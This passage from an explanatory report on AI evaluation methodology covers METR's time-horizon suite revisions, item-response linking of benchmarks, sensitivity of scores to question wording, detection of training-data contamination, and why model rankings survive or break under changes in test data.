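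The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap (129 to 211 days on the old suite, 107 to 161 on the new one), but the 34-day gap between the estimates is more surprising than it would be for two independent suites. METR points out that the intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites share many tasks. Luck in the choice of shared tasks affects both estimates alike and mostly cancels out of the difference.

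The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends even more on the starting year than on the change of tasks. Since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old suite, which implies about tenfold growth a year, and 89 days on the new one, which implies about 17-fold. Some readers nonetheless took the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, reported that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but the old suite's results since 2024 already implied the tenfold rate.

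### Software and statistical choices

METR changed its testing software at the same time, moving from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran three models in every combination of tasks and software. The resulting estimates, in minutes, differ slightly from the headline estimates.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
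|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and on the new tasks it made almost no difference. The result is less clear on the old tasks, where GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. For GPT-4o, changing either the software or the tasks alone lowers the estimated time horizon from about nine minutes to six. Without such a comparison, readers would probably have attributed GPT-4o's lower horizon entirely to the tasks.

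The statistical analysis also affects the results, especially for the strongest models. In a March 2026 note, METR said its curve fitting had included a penalty on steep slopes, which inflated the time horizons it estimated for recent models. Correcting this lowered those estimates by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers some recent estimates by as much as 35%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, estimated at about 12 hours. When METR recalculated the estimate as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, it fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. The easy tasks partly determine the estimate because there are hardly any long tasks to constrain the curve at the long end.

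Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five machine-learning tasks in which models mostly have to optimize something. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks for contamination found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

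When the tasks stay the same, the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times, including the effect of ignoring people's failed attempts. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. A new mix of tasks can change it, because it can raise one end of the scale and lower the other. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility the reanalysis could not test.

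### The suite in late 2026

Even with the added long tasks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added the last point on the chart for this suite, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

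In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks cover work that the old suite missed. But pooling them with coding tasks would lower a model's measured horizon even if its coding were as good as before, so the new results need a link to the old ones.

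### Labels, reruns and shared tasks

The simplest protection is to publish a version label with every score. METR labels its two suites 1.0 and 1.1, but labelling the tasks alone is not enough. The March correction lowered scores within version 1.1, so two figures for the same model, both correctly labelled 1.1, can differ by up to 20%. In August 2026, an explanation on METR's page for the current suite still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old suite's estimate rather than the new one of over three and a half hours. A complete label would identify the tasks, the testing software and the version of the analysis.

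Rerunning the old models on the new tasks is safer still but slow, since an evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The two doubling times therefore come from slightly different sets of models. Recalculating the old trend from only the models that also have new scores would remove that difference.

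If an old model is no longer available, an evaluator can still compare it with a newer one on the tasks both have attempted. METR kept 155 tasks in its suite but changed the definitions of 40, which leaves 115 for the comparison. Tasks for which only the human time changed still count, because the models faced the same problem both times.

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Model A solves 60 and model B solves 66. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the six-point difference has a standard error of 6.8 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose B solved eight tasks that A failed, A solved two that B failed, and both had the same outcome on the other 90. Comparing the models task by task then gives a standard error of only 3.1 points, because their results differ on just ten tasks. This makes the evidence that B is better much stronger, though still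 not conclusive.

This comparison applies only to the shared tasks. METR's old suite contained few long tasks, so two recent models might both solve nearly all the shared tasks and differ only on the ones METR added.

### Linking through common items

Linking uses the shared tasks to put complete results from two tests on one scale. It relies on item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability p, where

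log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Each analysis therefore has to choose its own zero point.

Imagine that one group of older models took an old test and a group of newer models took a new one. Each analysis sets its own group's average ability to zero. Model A scores 0.8 on the old scale and model B scores 0.3 on the new one, so B appears weaker. The tests have three items in common:

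| Common item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The items are identical, but they look easier on the new scale because the models that took the new test are better on average. Adding 1.0 to every value from the new test puts both tests on the same scale. B's ability becomes 1.3, which is 0.5 above A's. On an item that A solves half the time, B would succeed about 62% of the time.

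Now suppose item 3 leaked into the newer models' training data, and its difficulty on the new scale drops from 0.5 to −2.5. The average difference between the scales rises from 1.0 to 2.0. B's linked ability becomes 2.3, and its predicted success rate on the same item rises from 62% to 82%. Every other model that took the new test also gains one point, including any that never saw the leaked item. The newer models' ranking stays the same, but B's apparent improvement over A triples.

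An unnoticed edit can have the opposite effect. Suppose nothing leaked, but someone closed a loophole in the scoring of item 2, raising the item's difficulty on the new scale from −0.5 to 1.0. The average difference falls to 0.5, so B's linked ability is 0.8 and B appears no better than A. METR kept 155 tasks, but 40 of them have new definitions, so treating all 155 as common items would risk this kind of error.

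An evaluator can catch either problem by looking at the items separately. In the leak example, the differences are 1.0, 1.0 and 4.0, so item 3 stands out, and using the median instead of the average would keep the link at 1.0. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that educational testers routinely monitor reused items for such shifts, partly to find leaks. The check fails if all the common items leaked to a similar extent, because they would then all look easier by about the same amount, just as they would if the newer models were better. If model A is still available, rerunning it on only the added items, which neither model should have seen, would show which explanation is right.

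Even sound common items may link scores poorly. The simple formula assumes that a single ability explains success on all of them, but Opus 4.6 was unusually strong on RE-Bench, so a link based mainly on those five tasks would exaggerate its general ability. The common items also must not be too easy or too hard for either group, since we can put only an upper limit on the difficulty of an item that every model solves. Distant generations of models may therefore need a chain of several links, and the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a chain of four has one of 0.4, nearly as large as B's real lead in the example.

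### Publishing results item by item

None of these comparisons is possible if a benchmark reports only totals. Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish the results for each item, and have started a public collection, OpenEval, to hold them. Evaluators can use these results to find items that good models fail at least as often as weak ones, which can reveal a wrong answer key or a leak. They can also use them to determine whether a rise in the average comes from better models, contamination or a test that has become too easy, which the average alone can't show.

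METR's data are a good argument for the practice. Nguyen and Fithian were able to find the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes because METR's public data include the result of each run and the human time for each task. They could also compare their curves with METR's on results held out from the fitting, and their curves predicted success better overall.

Publishing more can increase the risk of contamination, particularly if it includes the content of the items and the models' responses, as Jiang and colleagues want. But linking requires only a stable identifier for each item, a record of any edits, and each model's successes and failures. METR keeps the text and solutions of about 85% of its tasks private but releases the results for all of them. An evaluator who does the same can let outsiders check a link without giving future models the answers, although outsiders still have to trust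 the record of which items changed.

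## Reworded questions and questions the model has already seen

Rewording a question can change whether a language model answers it correctly, even when the meaning stays the same. The model responds to the exact words, and some phrasings were much more common than others in its training text. Such rewording changes the input x but not the correct answer y, so it is a small covariate shift. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question, so you can't tell from its score how much the result depends on that wording.

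### Counting flips in both directions

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used language models to measure the effect. One model, the generator, rewrites each question in several ways, such as making it more polite, changing the names, setting it on a farm or turning it into a list of variables. A second model, the validator, discards any version whose correct answer has changed. It should accept "half an hour" in place of "30 minutes", but not "72 hours" in place of "8 days". The model being tested then answers the original and every remaining version once, and another model marks the answers.

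A question shows negative drift if the model gets the original right but at least one rewording wrong. It shows positive drift if the model gets the original wrong but at least one rewording right. Expressed as shares of all questions, the two rates turn a single score into an interval:

best = reported score + positive drift

worst = reported score − negative drift

The best score counts a question as correct if the model answers at least one wording correctly, and the worst score counts it only if the model answers every wording correctly.

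Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models on 500 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. About 20 rewordings per question passed validation. The best and worst scores were 74.7 percentage points apart on average. The table shows results for five of the models on GSM8K, and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Right answers lost | Wrong answers recovered |
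|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% | 83% |

As a share of the answers it had right, Mistral-7B lost much more than GPT-OSS-20B when questions were reworded, so by this measure the stronger models are less sensitive to wording. Thakur and colleagues conclude the opposite because strong models lose far more points than they gain, but a model that scores 95% has only five points to gain.

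The interval also widens as the number of rewordings grows. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting any wording right, independently of the others. It would answer every version correctly for 74% of questions with five rewordings and the original, but for only 34% with 20 rewordings and the original. Phi-4's worst score of 38% is therefore compatible with high accuracy on a typical rewording.

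Mistakes by the validator accumulate in the same way. If 2% of the rewordings had lost a necessary fact, about a third of the questions would have at least one faulty version among 20. No humans checked the validator or the marking, which Thakur and colleagues call the most important open question about their exact numbers. When they used other models as generator, validator and judge, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, but the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

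One of the paper's examples of the most harmful type of rewording also looks doubtful. This type breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, and it turned 48.9% of right answers into wrong ones. In the example, about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The shortened version printed in the paper contains none of the books' measurements. If the full version omits them too, Phi-4 was right and the validator was wrong.

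### Average accuracy over many wordings

For most claims about how well a model performs, average accuracy over many wordings is more useful than the highest or lowest accuracy. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) compared this average with accuracy on the original wording for seven small open models and eight tasks. They used 20 variants per question from a collection checked by human annotators. The two figures differed by up to 15 points, in either direction. On a rhyming task, for example, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on average across the variants, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. An evaluator therefore can't correct a benchmark by subtracting the same amount from every score.

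In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences were up to about eight points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA. Jo and Wilson calculate the uncertainty by resampling questions together with all their wordings. Treating each wording as a separate question would make the results look too precise, because 20 versions of one question provide less information than 20 different questions.

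*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) found an even smaller average effect for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the table. It scored 93.0% on 200 published GSM8K questions and 93.8% on two new wordings of each. This is compatible with its worst score of 27.6%, because a question counts toward that score only if the model answers every version correctly. *CleanScore*'s rewordings were also milder. They changed names and sentence structure but did not turn the problem into a program.

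Formatting can change a model's score even when the question stays the same. Evaluators often show a model several solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates these examples, testing 30 options. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a line break and 33.7% with "&", and scores for two other small models varied by 23.5 and 29.4 points. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the separator.

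GPT-4o's scores ranged from 78.6% with "@" as the separator to 33.0% with "?", but averaged 69.3%, so the question mark was an extreme case. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Llama-3.1-70B's spread was slightly smaller than the 8B model's on MMLU but larger on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Telling the 70B model which separator to expect raised its CommonsenseQA average from 52.2% to 77.8%, which suggests that many of its errors came from misreading the layout rather than from a lack of knowledge.

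### What contamination changes

Unlike rewording, contamination leaves the test unchanged. But because the model has already seen the items, they are no longer independent of it, so the test loss L(S) falls below the population loss L(D) even though the distribution D is the same. This difference is part of the adaptivity gap in the earlier identity.

A simple model shows when it matters. Let a be the share of items the model could solve without having seen them, and m the share whose answers it remembers. If it is equally likely to remember easy and hard items,

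score = a + m(1 − a)

A model that has memorized 20% of the answers would score 68% if it could solve 60% of the items unaided, a gain of eight points. If it could solve 95% unaided, the same amount of memorization would add only one point.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by which defences fail to stop it. In direct contamination, the training data contain the test items and their answers, as OpenAI found for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the test secret prevents this, but it doesn't help if the model has learned the public material the questions were based on. Even new questions can follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Whether these last two cases make a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to show. Training on similar problems may improve accuracy on the whole distribution D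 but leave the model unable to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Direct contamination can cover nearly all of a test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and kept writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test sets, with answers that were not in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the misspelling "examble" in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

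Such recitation is strong evidence that a model has seen the test, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates the scores with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks then falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last among the four models. This method is too harsh for estimating ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

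On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, and the recalculation lowers its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But these figures imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of the others. The six-point difference is probably a better guide to the inflation than the 74-point fall. It could still understate the inflation, since the model may have seen the other problems without reciting them word for word.

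### Fresh items, from GSM1k to altered programming tasks

A fresh-item test compares a model's score on published questions with its score on new, unpublished ones of the same kind. The best-known example is GSM1k, the 2024 rebuild of GSM8K described earlier. Some models scored up to about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models scored almost the same on both. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people could tell the two sets apart. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

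The leading models' developers may have removed GSM8K from their training data, or the models may have been good enough to gain little from having seen it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The second explanation also fits the formula above, in which a leak adds little to a score that would be high anyway.

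The drops that did occur also reflect factors other than leaked questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, assigned a fairly low probability to the text of GSM8K, so there was little sign that it had memorised the problems. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual steps of solutions, which may have taught it the right reasoning without showing it the questions. Developers can also cause a drop by collecting training problems similar to those in the old test, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

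A 2026 successor, MaxxBench, alters existing tasks so that a remembered solution should no longer pass. It starts from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, according to *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026). MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the hidden tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

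These drops are larger than those on GSM1k but harder to interpret. The comparison includes no human results and no model known to be free of contamination. Both models' scores also fell by similar amounts, as one would expect if the altered tasks were simply harder.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, provides more specific evidence. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check vocal ranges that the instructions never give. When asked to list the task's instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges. According to an automatic judge, it also stated hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, whereas its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1 of 63. A match on vocal ranges could come from general knowledge of music, but the older model presumably had much of that knowledge too, so the increase is stronger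 evidence than any one example.

### Telling memorisation, difficulty and sensitivity apart

A lower score on new or reworded questions may mean that the model memorised the old ones, that the new ones are harder, or that the model is sensitive to wording. Each explanation predicts different results in control experiments.

| Control | Memorised old items | Harder new items | Sensitivity to wording |
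|---|---|---|---|
| People attempt both sets | Similar scores | Usually lower scores on the new set | Similar scores |
| Models older than the test attempt both sets | No drop | A drop | No consistent direction |
| One rewording of each question | Mostly right to wrong | Mostly right to wrong | Flips in both directions, about equally |
| Rewordings of questions never published | No drop | A drop, if rewriting makes questions harder | Flips in both directions, about equally |

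Human scores are the usual check on whether new questions are harder, and on GSM1k they suggested that the questions were not. The check is only partial, because people and models find different things hard. New questions may also be easier, which can hide contamination. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones, and the 28 models tested scored 3.8 points lower on average on the public ones. If contamination had raised the public scores by three points, this comparison would not have revealed it.

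Models older than the test provide a more direct control, but they are often too weak. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which probably solve so few problems in either set that a moderate difference in difficulty would hardly show. Models old enough not to have seen current programming tests may solve almost none of the problems in them.

An evaluator can instead deliberately train a model on the test questions and compare its scores before and after. In *CoEval* (2026), a small model first scored 62.5% on public science questions and 53% on fresh ones. After training on the public questions, it scored 100% and 74%, a gap of 26 points. Since a gap of about 10 points existed before this training, only about 16 points can be attributed to memorising the questions during it. The fresh score also rose by 21 points, so the training taught the model something that carried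 over to new questions.

Comparing many models helps detect contamination that affects only some of them. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations twice, once from its public questions and once from its private ones. The two estimates agreed closely (a correlation of about 0.97), and no model looked much better on the public set. This comparison should have revealed a large leak confined to a few models, but it might miss one that helped every model equally, particularly if the same models' answers had been used to set the difficulty of the questions.

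Counting flips, the answers that change between right and wrong, reveals differences that average scores hide. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly and 74 after one rewording of each. It may have lost 16 correct answers and gained 10, or lost six and gained none. If the original wording were no different from any other, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, whatever the model's accuracy. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would then occur by chance about one time in three, but six flips all in one direction would occur only one time in 32. The second result suggests that the original questions have some advantage, but it doesn't show whether that comes from memorisation or clearer wording.

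Thakur and colleagues' results show such an advantage. Rewriting questions in the form of a program turned 41.2% of right answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. The models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly, so this is very roughly 24 losses and nine gains per 100 questions. If the models were only sensitive to wording, losses and gains would be about equal. The extra losses could come from memorised originals, awkward rewordings or mistakes by the validator. The study could not tell these apart because it had no questions known to be new to the models.

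Opoku and Banahene added that control by writing 100 unpublished questions, rewording them the same way as the published ones, and using the results to estimate the ordinary effect of rewording. This effect can be large. They cite an analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

In an audit of five open models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a school science test, scores on the published wording were between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher than scores on reworded questions. No result met the audit's standard for a sign of prior exposure to the questions. But the standard was so strict that it would have caught a ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits.

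A more basic weakness of rewording as a test for contamination is that training on a question can also raise accuracy on rewordings of it. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 published GSM8K questions. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would therefore show only six points of the 25-point gain. About 76% of the gain carried over to the rewordings, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%, so the comparison might show none of it.

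On ARC-Challenge, one model gained 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the rewordings, because the rewordings kept the answer options and the model had memorised the correct one. With the options reworded too, it still gained 24 points. Similar scores on original and reworded questions are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the originals. New questions with different answers are a stronger test, because remembering the old answers doesn't help.

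## When rankings survive a change of test data

Both image replications showed that a new test set can lower every model's score and still leave the models in almost the same order. To see how general this is, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on many pairs of distributions. For most pairs, a model's accuracy on one distribution predicted its accuracy on the other almost exactly, but for a few the relation was weak. Rankings of language models have since proved less stable than those of image classifiers, partly for reasons that have little to do with the test questions.

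### Thousands of models on one line

In each experiment, Miller and colleagues trained a set of models on examples from one distribution, D. They tested every model on held-out examples from D and on a test set from another distribution, D′, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models ranged from large neural networks to nearest neighbours, a method that copies the label of the most similar training example.

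They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the number z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches both ends, so a rise from 97% to 98% covers about seven times the distance of a rise from 50% to 51%.

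On this scale, the points for most pairs lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
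| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images moved it along the line but hardly ever away from it. The existing theory had not predicted anything so regular. It only limited how far the two accuracies could differ:

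|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between the distributions. When the distance is large, the bound allows almost any model to overtake almost any other.

Even a high R² doesn't guarantee that models with similar scores will keep their order. Suppose the new scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.996, their scatter around the line would have a standard deviation of about 0.025, or nearly one percentage point for a model that scores 70%. Such a fit is good evidence that a five-point lead will persist, but not that a half-point lead will.

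### Skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues had already described a simple model that produces such a line, though they warned against taking it as the true explanation. Each test item has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier answers the item correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), so it is right half the time when its skill equals the difficulty. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

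Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is at most s. Z and τ are independent and normal, so their sum is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Over the whole test set, therefore,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, this is just z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). Now take an old test set with parameters μ₁ and σ₁ and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂. Solving the first equation for s and putting the result into the second gives

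z₂ = u·z₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The skill s has dropped out, so every classifier lies on the same line. Since u is always positive, the order can't change.

For example, suppose σ² is 3 for both test sets, so both square roots are 2, and the average difficulty rises by 1. Then u = 1 and v = −0.5. A classifier that scored 70% on the old set scores 51% on the new one, one that scored 90% scores 78%, and one that scored 98% scores 94%. The losses are about 19, 12 and 4 points, even though difficulty rose by the same amount for all three.

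This helps to interpret the CIFAR-10 replication, in which better models lost fewer percentage points. The drops for the seven models in the main table of Recht and colleagues' paper range from 2.9 to 12.5 points, but on the probit scale they are all between 0.42 and 0.47. The better models were therefore probably no more robust than the others. They started closer to 100%, where the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points.

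The usual drop in accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10's own images and partly from the new images being harder for current methods. Miller and colleagues tested models trained only on ImageNet, so their training did not favour the old test set over the new one. When accuracy on the new set was plotted against accuracy on the old, these models fell on a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to equal accuracy on both sets but still below it.

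The derivation assumes that each classifier can be described by a single skill. That assumption fails for the two invented models at the start of this report. One is better on easy items and the other on hard ones, so changing the mix of items could reverse their ranking.

### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients, and the task is to decide whether a small patch contains tumour. Miller and colleagues trained models on images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models that scored 95% on images from the original hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

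The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. A plausible explanation is that several rules work equally well on the training images, some based on cell shape and others on colours specific to those hospitals' stains. The original accuracy doesn't show which kind a model uses. Consistent with this, training on altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably, though it didn't eliminate it. The test set may also contain less information than its size suggests, because patches from the same slide look alike. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with a CIFAR-10 test set made of near-copies of a few images, accuracy on the new data varied much more.

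Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44 on CIFAR-10 images. Natural images vary a lot in some features, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as fine texture. Noise of equal strength in every feature barely affects the first kind but can obscure the second.

Two classifiers that each use one feature to separate two classes can score the same on clean data but very differently once noise is added. If the first classifier's feature has class averages of +2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second's has averages of +0.2 and −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, both score 97.7%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 96.3% and the second's to 65.3%. If the noise doubled the variance of each feature, both would score 92.1%. Miller and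 colleagues tested this idea by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93.

In these two cases the relation weakens. It can also reverse, so that the models that score best on the old data score worst on the new. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong training labels, models that memorise them, and features irrelevant to the task.

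In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks to say whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five, with the colour giving a partly reliable hint. They gave some training images the wrong label and trained each network until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on digits whose colours were a less reliable hint. Networks that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

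Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 models on satellite images, using a dataset that other researchers had built so that the region was a misleading clue to the type of object. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models memorised them, models with higher accuracy on the original distribution again tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. Without the wrong labels, the relation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, when early stopping or other limits on the models kept them from memorising every label.

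A network can reproduce a wrong label only by using accidental details of that image, because the digit's shape indicates the right label. These details do little harm on similar data. But if the new distribution shifts many of them in an unfavourable direction, their small effects add up and overwhelm the real signal. More training data can make this worse because it adds more wrong labels to memorise, even as it raises accuracy on the original distribution.

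The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a careful dataset would contain, and the misleading link to the region was artificial too. The results show why a reversal can happen, but not that it is common.

### Why ImageNet rankings were steadier

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them online and reused them for years. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings carry over to other data even when accuracies do not.

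*ImageNot* (2024), by Salaudeen and Hardt, tests this claim on a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on this dataset from scratch. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much. Because they retrained every network, the result shows which designs learn best, but not whether a network already trained on ImageNet would keep its rank on such different images.

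Retraining also gave every design the same training data, which Hardt thinks language model comparisons lack. Hardt compares a weaker model trained on more test-like material to a worse student who crammed harder for the exam.

His other explanation is that language model rankings often combine many tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the overall ranking uses each model's average place. A wins with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that finish last on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's average place becomes 2.00 and B's stays at 1.67, so B wins, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders. He also argues that rankings based on more diverse tasks are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

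If unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between rankings, giving every model the same preparation should make them agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models as released, then ranked them again after training each one on the benchmark's own training questions. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite order fell from roughly 24% to 12% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

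After the extra training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, which is close to the single skill in Recht and colleagues' derivation. This is good support for Hardt's explanation, with some reservations. The researchers left out six benchmarks where the training had odd results, such as failing to improve many of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings of models that differ so much in size are more likely to match than rankings of close competitors. Finally, the method ranks models by what they can do after further training, so anyone who plans to use a model as released still needs to know how it performs without that training.

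### The same questions under 26 configurations

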